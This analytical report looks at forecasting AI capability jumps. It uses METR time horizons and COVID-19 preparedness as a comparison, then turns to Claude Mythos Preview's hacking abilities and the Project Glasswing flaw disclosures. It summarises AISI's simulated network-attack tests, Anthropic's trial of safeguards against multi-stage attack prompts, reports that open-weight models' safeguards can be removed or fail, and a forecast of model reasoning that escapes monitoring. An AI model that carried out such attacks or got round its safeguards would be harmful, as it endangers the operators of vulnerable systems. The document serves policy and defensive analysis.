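METR's time horizons rest on much the same idea as the 30-step task. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that AI agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single action. If every step has the same chance of success, a model that gets 90% of steps right will finish about half of 7-step tasks. At 99%, it will finish about half of 69-step tasks.

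To estimate a horizon, METR pays skilled programmers to do each task, runs the AI on it six times, and fits a curve of the AI's success against the time the programmers took. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The model doesn't necessarily have even odds on every task of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who let it retry would gain only on the last group.

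*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and that growth might have sped up in 2024. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days for the whole series and 89 days for the data since 2024. A one-hour horizon would grow to 13 hours in two years at the slower rate and to nearly 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, at the faster one. Planners who assume the wrong rate will therefore be badly wrong about 2028, even if they know exactly what today's models can do.

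The faster rate is also less certain, because few of the tasks are still hard enough to measure the newest models. Since May 2026 METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and its estimates had become imprecise well before that. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is eleven months of progress at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

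Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated AI time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

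This doesn't explain away the recent speed-up, because progress seems to have been faster on the harder stretch. By Lee's figures, the horizon rose from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months over the easy stretch. Between o1 and Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three and a half months, or every five if the true horizon for Opus 4.6 is only 5 hours.

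### Tests and real work

The more serious doubts are about what the horizon measures. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that the sample of people used to time them was small and biased. METR acknowledges that its tasks can be scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely carry penalties for mistakes. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus adds that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that models have much more room to improve at 80% or 95%. That matters a great deal to a company that wants to replace an engineer, but it is less reassuring about attackers, who can often tolerate failed attempts.

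Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he puts the horizon on real work at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolations from test scores gave values 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap comes from the people who did the timing. Naam notes that an expert who knows a codebase may need only a tenth of the time that METR's hired programmers take, but the extrapolated values would still be three or four times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied, which is harder to explain by the choice of people.

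Other evidence from late 2026 supports this. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a trial of six models, including two at the top of its index, on tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that required judgement. For example, when METR had them design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

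None of this shows that the trend on well-defined tasks is wrong, but it does mean planners should ask what kind of task a hazard involves. Breaking into a computer has a clear test of success, so it resembles METR's tasks more than most office work does. The steep curve may therefore be more relevant for the government worried about power station software.

### A jump or a change of pace

Forecasters can't tell from a single surprising model whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. AI Impacts therefore waited for a second early result before drawing a new trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, describes a statistical method for detecting accelerations, though Epoch AI cautions that the method assumes one abrupt change in the trend and that a real acceleration may be more gradual.

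Claude Mythos Preview, known mainly for its hacking skills, raised the question in 2026 of whether AI progress had jumped once or sped up. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out a one-time jump at Mythos with an unchanged pace otherwise, though he concedes that the company's public models alone could fit that pattern.

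Those models' scores became known through four METR researchers who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They found that the company's scores on its own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the old rate was 14 points a year, the new rate would add about 53 points in two years, while a one-time step of 7 points followed by the old rate would add 35.

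METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the change. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but called that number very uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any return to normal look like an acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that employees gave much larger estimates in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster to the same degree.

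Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the public report, and co-founder Sam McCandlish said that evidence might have helped competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The 1.9 figure is therefore decent evidence that progress on well-defined tasks sped up at one company, but weak evidence about why. If the newest points on the curve belong to unreleased models, governments and others who rely on public scores will learn of a change in pace months after the developers do.

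### Which ability, and in which month

In 2013, a chart of speech recognition scores would have given a fair idea of the scores for 2015. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that the chart would not have suggested that reading comprehension scores would start rising rapidly after 2016.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolation generally works well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree and badly for tasks it can't do at all. He reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table doesn't include programming, mathematics or image generation, which people considered central by 2025.

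For abilities with no trend, Erdil bases his forecast on the human brain. Developers can already match his estimate of the computation a person's brain performs up to the age of 30, but they lack an equally good learning algorithm. He assumes that the computation needed to find one is equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude between what developers have used so far, at most about 10^30 operations, and an evolutionary upper limit of 10^45. If the amount they have used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those fifteen orders of magnitude, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is higher than 10% because developers have shortcuts that evolution lacked.

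This at least gives planners a probability, which they couldn't get from a trend line. But the probability depends heavily on how he spreads his uncertainty between the two limits, and he offers little evidence for that choice. It also applies to human-level AI as a whole, so planners can't use it to predict whether AI will become skilled at hacking or at biology first.

Extrapolation can fail even for an ability that researchers are tracking. Using data up to April 2026, one group forecast how long a task models could do without writing out their reasoning, which matters because nobody can monitor unwritten reasoning. Their median forecast was that the 50% horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though the model did so well on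 the tests that anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible. If the true value is near 30 minutes, Astra reached that level at least three years earlier than forecast, while Epoch AI's general index stayed close to its usual trend.

The government with the vulnerable power stations can still use the general trend to set a budget. At 14 points a year, the index will rise about 21 points in eighteen months. Naam quotes a rule of thumb that each 5-point rise has accompanied a doubling of the 80% time horizon, so officials should expect a little over four doublings on well-defined software tasks. They can't use the trend to predict whether a model will first complete an attack in the third month or the fifteenth. They will get better warning if testers break the attack into steps and score each new model on each step, starting while models still fail the whole attack every time.

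## Pandemics: comparing forecasts with preparedness

COVID-19 reached almost every country within months of appearing, so researchers can compare countries that had prepared for a pandemic with countries that hadn't. Nobody can yet make that comparison for a jump in AI capability. Governments also used forecasts from the start of the pandemic, so researchers can check how those performed too.

People had foreseen a pandemic, but not when it would come. Besides the textbook warnings that Tetlock and colleagues cite, two dangerous coronaviruses had already spread from animals to people, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012. In October 2019, two American organisations published a Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. But nobody could have learned from the index that a pandemic was only months away.

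### Forecasts of beds and deaths

*Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner, 2020) collected badly wrong forecasts from the first months of the pandemic. John Ioannidis is a professor of medicine at Stanford, and his co-authors are statisticians.

| Forecast from spring 2020 | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital beds needed in New York State | up to 140,000 | 18,569 patients on 10 April |
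| Deaths in Georgia in the month after reopening | over 23,000 | 896 |
| US deaths per day by 1 June | about 3,000 | 731 |
| Total US deaths by the end of June | 350,000 | about 123,000 |

These cases can't show how often forecasts failed, because the critics chose them as examples of failure. The last forecast was also less wrong about scale than about timing. According to *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*, the United States eventually recorded more than a million deaths, so it did pass 350,000, but later than forecast. The timing error would mislead an official ordering ventilators for June, but not one deciding whether to pay for a vaccine.

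Ioannidis made a large error in the other direction. In April 2020 he said that COVID-19 would probably kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season, but the toll was three times as high by the end of June. He later published what he called a fool's confession, explaining that he had not allowed for the devastation in nursing homes, where data were mostly unavailable.

Forecasters who predicted too many deaths have a partial defence, because people act on forecasts. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* points out that the largest predicted death tolls described what would happen if nobody intervened, and that a dire prediction can reduce infections by changing people's behaviour. Ioannidis and colleagues warn against crediting lockdowns with the whole gap between predictions and outcomes. Death totals alone can't show how much of the gap was due to lockdowns, since nobody observed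 the same epidemic without them.

Short-range forecasts are a fairer test because people have less time to react to them. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluates about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams, which predicted weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. Intervals that should have contained the outcome 95% of the time did so less than half the time while cases were rising in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that about two thirds of the models did worse than assuming that case numbers would stay the same, and a third did worse than a straight-line trend. Forecasts that combined models did best in the first evaluation, but in the second no approach was consistently better than the others.

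Much of the difficulty in forecasting a pandemic comes from exponential growth. New York's governor said that infections in his state had been doubling nearly every three days. At that rate, infections grow about a thousandfold in 30 days, but if they double every four days, they grow only about 180-fold. A one-day error in the doubling time can therefore make a forecast of infections a month later wrong by a factor of more than five.

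### Taleb's case for acting early

Taleb and colleagues thought both the forecasters and their critics were mistaken. They argued that pandemic deaths are so fat-tailed that a single predicted number describes the risk poorly, even if it turns out to be right. They wanted officials to slow the spread of a new disease before anyone could estimate how many people it would kill. The main measures they proposed were quarantines for travellers from far away, limits on events where one person could infect many others, and cheap protection such as masks. They saw lockdowns as the result of failing to take these steps in time.

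Two of them had already argued for early action in a note published in January 2020, so they didn't reach that view in hindsight. The note also shows that people could argue for precautions without forecasting the death toll. But a new virus was already spreading in China when the note was published, so the example supports responding quickly to an early sign rather than preparing without one.

Ioannidis and colleagues replied that precautions can do harm too. Taleb's side had compared waiting for evidence to waiting for a crash before putting on a seat belt. Ioannidis's group answered that a seat belt costs almost nothing, whereas a long lockdown is more like banning all commuting. They also asked whether officials should prepare for a worst case with a 0.1% chance or one with a 0.001% chance, and at what cost.

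Their best example of a harmful precaution is freeing hospital beds for an expected surge of patients. New York sent thousands of infected patients to nursing homes, where the virus could reach the people most likely to die of it. Hospitals elsewhere postponed cancer treatment to make room for COVID-19 patients who mostly never came. The example gives some support to both sides, because it is a case against preparing on the basis of a bad forecast, but an official with no forecast would still have had to decide how many beds to free.

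The two groups disagreed less about the first weeks of the pandemic than their language suggests. Ioannidis and colleagues accepted that an immediate lockdown made sense while tens of millions of deaths seemed possible, and they supported masks in suitable settings. They wanted officials to relax the measures as data on the virus improved. Taleb and colleagues thought that learning more about the disease would not make the tail of the distribution any less dangerous, so reassuring data gave officials little reason to relax the measures.

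If one alarming outbreak in twenty becomes a pandemic, responding to every such outbreak is worthwhile only if each response costs less than a twentieth of the loss it would avert in a pandemic. A few weeks of quarantine for travellers might easily cost less than that, but a year-long lockdown for every outbreak probably would not. Ioannidis and colleagues expect such choices to become more common because scientists are getting better at detecting new epidemics.

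### Whether better-prepared countries had fewer deaths

The Global Health Security Index scores each country from 0 to 100 based on its ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, its health system, its compliance with international norms and its "risk environment", which includes political stability and infrastructure. If preparation worked, countries with high scores should have had fewer deaths.

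Early studies suggested that better-prepared countries tended to report somewhat more deaths. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (2020) found a correlation of +0.31 between preparedness scores and deaths per million people up to 1 July 2020. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the correlation across the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom reversed as the pandemic went on, from +0.52 early in the pandemic to none by the end of 2020 and −0.55 by July 2021.

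Comparisons of reported deaths had two further problems. Countries with weak health systems miss many deaths, in some cases reporting only one in 50 or 100. Countries with high scores also tend to have older populations, and COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both in 183 countries. Instead of reported deaths, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number that would normally have occurred. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number expected if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the US rate. A country with 100,000 excess deaths and 50,000 expected deaths has a ratio of 2.

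Before the age correction, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11, which could be due to chance. After the correction, it was −0.39. When the researchers also adjusted for national income, each additional 5 points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, a difference equal to about 12% of the world average of 1.79.

That is a meaningful difference, but the researchers found it using estimates of excess deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, and could not reproduce it with figures from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. They point out that those two models rely more on reported deaths, which brings back some of the under-counting. This is a reasonable defence, but the finding still depends on one institute's estimates of deaths that many countries never counted. Some of the researchers also worked for the Nuclear Threat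 Initiative, which helped to create the index.

In *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma and others (2024) later separated the corrections for missing data and age. They compared deaths 300 days after each country's first case, again allowing for income. Each 10% increase in the index was associated with a 3% higher rate of reported deaths. After correcting for missing data, the associated death rate was 7% lower, and after also correcting for age, it was 10% lower. Even the last figure is only borderline evidence of a link, because its 95% interval runs from no difference to a reduction of almost 20%.

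Prosperity may explain much of what remains. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries with complete monthly death records. Countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link weakened when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. In most years it was no longer statistically significant in either group. This suggests that a high score partly measures how rich and well governed a country is. The study doesn't show that preparation was useless, because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real effect harder to detect and the sample contains few poor countries.

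The 2023 study's separate correlations show the same pattern. Countries' death ratios correlated more strongly with government effectiveness (−0.60) than with emergency planning (−0.27), practising response plans (−0.12) or emergency response operations (−0.03). These figures aren't adjusted for income, and a score for having a plan may reflect little of the plan's quality. They still fit Wildavsky's view that wealth and capable organisations protect people from hazards nobody predicted. Specific preparations may matter too, since Jang and colleagues found that early detection was one of only two parts of the index, along with the risk environment, clearly associated with lower mortality in 2021.

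The index strongly predicted mortality in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with it in island countries, according to a briefing from PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand. Many islands could keep the virus out by closing their borders, whatever their scores for hospitals and laboratories. This fits Taleb and colleagues' emphasis on stopping infected travellers early, although countries with long land borders can't easily do the same.

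### Eleven months to a vaccine

The clearest success of preparation came from laboratory research that began long before COVID-19. Vaccine makers needed to train the immune system to recognise the spike protein, which coronaviruses use to enter cells. The protein changes shape during entry, and antibodies work best against the earlier shape. In 2017, researchers studying MERS reported that two small changes to the MERS virus's spike protein would hold it in that shape.

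Other researchers had been working on vaccines made from messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. Developers can adapt the method to different diseases by changing the instructions. Early versions caused too much inflammation, but in 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed that chemically altered RNA largely avoided this.

Chinese scientists released the new virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Within two days, the US National Institutes of Health and Moderna settled on the sequence for their vaccine, using the two changes worked out for MERS. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. Britain authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, 326 days after the virus's sequence was released, and the United States authorised Moderna's on 18 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years.

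The researchers prepared for another coronavirus without predicting, or needing to predict, when it would appear. They focused on one family of viruses because SARS and MERS had given them reason to think that another dangerous coronavirus was likely enough to justify years of work. If a new strain of influenza had caused the pandemic, mRNA could still have helped, but the work on the coronavirus spike protein would have been no use.

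People remember this research because it succeeded, so we can't use it to estimate how often such investments succeed. Researchers have been trying to make an HIV vaccine since the 1980s without success. Even though preparation for a coronavirus vaccine went well, the pandemic still did great harm. The World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Designing the vaccine took days, but testing it and producing enough doses took far longer. To save more lives in 2020, a government would have had to find ways to shorten those stages before the pandemic.

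### What carries over to AI

The vaccine is a real example of doing the slow parts first. For the government with vulnerable power stations, the equivalent of mRNA would be a system for testing and installing software repairs quickly. Engineers could build it without knowing when an AI system will start finding flaws or which flaws it will find. They would also have to practise the slowest stage, which may be checking that a repair doesn't shut down the plant. Even a repair written in an hour would give no protection until it was installed, and approval could take three months.

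The record of epidemic forecasting applies less directly to AI. Epidemic forecasters did worst when case numbers were changing quickly, which is a reason for caution about relying on a smooth AI trend. But an epidemic that doubles every three days grows a thousandfold in a month, while an AI time horizon that doubles every four months grows by about a fifth in the same period. Officials therefore have more time to correct a mistaken forecast of AI capability, at least while the trend continues. They may have much less time once an attacker starts running thousands of copies of a capable system.

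Pandemics also recur, so forecasters can estimate how often they happen without knowing the date of the next one. Even that reference class is disputed. Ioannidis and colleagues objected that Taleb's list of 72 epidemics included none that began in sub-Saharan Africa before 1920, which suggests that historians missed many. Taleb's estimate of the tail held up in random samples from the list, but a similar check isn't possible for AI catastrophes because no such list exists.

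Another difference is that AI developers spend huge sums to make each model more capable than the last, whereas the coronavirus evolved into Delta and Omicron by mutation and selection. Forecasters can follow that spending and test new models, so they have more to go on than someone trying to guess when a virus will jump from an animal to a person. But the same spending can make defences obsolete. Engineers who protect a power station against this year's models may have to start again when developers release the next ones.

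Governments will also find it hard to check whether their preparations for AI work. Researchers had 183 countries to compare after COVID-19 and still disagree about how much the index predicted. An index of readiness for AI would also have to separate the effects of preparation from those of wealth, probably with far fewer cases. The early COVID-19 studies are a reason not to judge such an index on the first few months after an incident, when the countries that report the most harm may be those best at detecting it.

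## Claude Mythos Preview and the time it gave defenders

The closest thing so far to a test of preparations for a jump in AI capability came in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld the model from the public and gave access to organisations that maintain important software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model.

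### How far ahead of the trend it was

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures time horizons for hacking tasks much as METR does for software tasks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon at an 80% success rate was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. That revision alone would have upset many plans, because an eightfold rise in task length takes two years at the first rate and 14 months at the second.

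Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the same month, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI's figures allow a rough estimate of the jump. AISI put the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. By April 2026, that would have grown to 29 minutes on the slower trend and 45 minutes on the faster one. But Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt. If its true horizon was eight hours, it was about 16 months ahead of the faster trend and 32 months ahead of the slower one.

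These figures could easily be too high. Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best hacking model of its time, and if the best one had twice its horizon, the lead shrinks to 11 months on the faster trend and 24 on the slower. The figures also rest on only six tasks, and AISI had timed few people on them. Even the highest figure is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a "moderate" discontinuity, but a jump of that size could take up all the time needed to build a defence that takes a year or two.

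AISI also runs a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. If all the steps were equally hard, these results would imply success rates of 96.3% and 98.4% per step, so a small gain at each step could have doubled the rate of complete attacks. The difference could also be luck, since each version made only ten attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which no model had managed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, and this is better evidence of improvement. No one was defending the simulated networks, so the results are weak evidence of how either version would perform against well-protected organisations.

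Gary Marcus has pointed out that Mythos Preview was near the trend on Epoch AI's general index. This doesn't contradict AISI's results. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. An ordinary gain in those skills could therefore produce a large gain on tests of long attacks. Marcus's point is a good reason not to treat Mythos Preview as proof that AI as a whole had leapt ahead, but the hacking results matter more than the index to a bank or a power company assessing its risk.

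In the terms used earlier, the event was undated rather than unimagined, because there had been some public warning. On 6 March, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025. Anyone who read this had a month's notice that AI could find serious flaws in well-tested software. They couldn't have known that Mozilla would soon fix 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after testing Mythos Preview.

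### Who got access, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of 7 April, explains why the release was restricted. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected the same ability to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers, and had no safeguards strong enough to stop customers from misusing the model.

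The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledges that the first group had few members from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Many organisations in a similar position to the government with vulnerable power stations therefore had to wait two months, and by then GPT-5.5 was available.

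Access widened again later in the year. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports that the company put Mythos Preview's successor into a commercial security product in August and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software. In October, Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing with three levels of access. The lowest is for defensive work, the middle adds authorised test attacks, and the highest is for a few organisations with permission to test systems such as power grids.

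Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports Anthropic's own test of these levels. Claude Opus 5.5 tried ten multi-stage attacks five times each. The safeguards for ordinary customers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Four attempts succeeded under the safeguards for defensive users, and 34 succeeded under those for authorised test attackers. So a developer can sell a model widely without giving every customer its full hacking ability, although 50 straightforward attempts don't show how the safeguards would hold up against someone determined to get round them.

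### Flaws found and flaws repaired

After the first month, partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. In its progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic concluded that software security was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and repair flaws, rather than by how quickly they could find them.

The open-source part of the project shows this most clearly, because Anthropic publishes running totals. The first column combines the progress report with counts that *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) took from the company's site in May. The second uses figures that Anthropic (2026) gave in November.

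| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws repaired | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of repaired flaws doubled, but the backlog tripled. Between the two dates maintainers repaired about 23 flaws a week and received about 150 new reports a week. At that pace they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports. The real situation is probably somewhat better, because many of the reports were recent, maintainers sometimes make repairs without announcing them, and some reports will turn out to be mistaken. But the counts don't measure how many users have installed the repairs.

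Most of the delay comes from people having to check what the models find. Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce suspected flaws and write the reports, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 suspected flaws. They judged 94% of the ones they reviewed to be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to maintainers without this independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request, which left the maintainers to check them. Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

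CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partners found far more flaws in their own software, at least 129,000 verified between April and July, and that Anthropic's scans of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of these were high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that developers had released over 9,300 patches so far and that the data came from only 33 organisations. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws, though a single patch can repair several.

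Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher, but outsiders can't check this. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that when a company such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly repairs its own software, nothing appears in the public record.

### What the critics counted

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project a fantastic public relations move. He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asked for trust instead of releasing details. AISI's tests are some evidence against his claim about the model's ability, since no earlier model had finished AISI's simulated attack. However, the tests measured the ability to carry out an attack more than the ability to find unknown flaws. His complaint about missing details still applies to the partners'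 figures.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, gave a harsher assessment. It counted 217 repairs, about a third of Anthropic's figure of 629. Cornelißen traced the difference to two ways of counting. Anthropic's detailed list marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while its headline total includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a repair, whether or not they replied to the report. The larger number is the better measure of repairs, but it is still only 12% of reported flaws.

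VulnCheck's complaint about quality is harder to dismiss. Maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen mentions an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Of 1,752 flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, reviewers confirmed 91% as real but only 62% as serious, according to Anthropic's own figures from May. Exaggerated ratings do harm because they take up the time of maintainers, who have the least to spare.

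VulnCheck also linked 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. But the number could be low either because attackers had no interest in the other flaws or because defenders repaired them first. Without knowing what attackers would have found by themselves, we can't tell from this number whether Project Glasswing prevented any attacks.

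### How long the window lasted

An adaptation window is the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments can't stop capabilities from spreading and should use this time to adapt. The length of the window depends on which actors would threaten defenders once they caught up.

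If the defenders' head start ended when any rival had a similar model, it lasted only weeks, until OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But OpenAI, like Anthropic, kept its model on its own computers, where it could monitor users and block attacks. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that some might release them without such protections.

Open-weight models are a more useful marker. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, from June, roughly matched the best closed models from February on tests of single skills, and a closed model from November 2025 on simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4-Pro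 matched a closed model five months older on single skills but did worse on the 32-step attack. AISI put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between early August and early November 2026, counting from 7 April. But AISI said that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will reproduce jumps like those of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government testers, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that it beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks. The July test doesn't show whether another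 open-weight model caught up by November.

Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a full attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a cheap open-weight model eventually succeeds 3 times in 10, as Mythos Preview first did, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes five attempts has an 83% chance of at least one success. A modest success rate is therefore little reassurance to defenders once the model is freely available.

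Defenders can also run out of time on individual flaws. A flaw they know about but haven't repaired is safe only while nobody else finds it. If others have a 10% chance of finding it each month, it has a 73% chance of staying secret for three months. At 40% a month, that chance drops to 22%. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that Anthropic changed its rules in November because different models increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, it will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90.

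VulnCheck's figures fit that explanation. The number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 in early September to about 1,670 in early November. Some of the rise may only reflect when Anthropic updated its list, which it does in large, infrequent batches.

The shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers who were already behind. When Anthropic announced it, the company was still holding serious reports that had passed the old 90-day deadline. Anthropic will agree separate timetables for critical infrastructure, such as power stations, and for other software that is hard to update. But the extra time only helps if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime.

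### Resilience or extraordinary government action

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal" technology, one whose effects will resemble those of electricity or the internet. He agreed that its effect on jobs had been slow so far. But he thought AI's risks were abnormal, because AI systems can gain dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. In his view, this could justify extraordinary government action, including rules that stop companies from selling products considered too dangerous.

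Narayanan and Kapoor replied in May 2026 in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University. They call government action more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that aren't directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject all such action, and they think testing models before release, which ranks low on their scale, could give defenders time to prepare.

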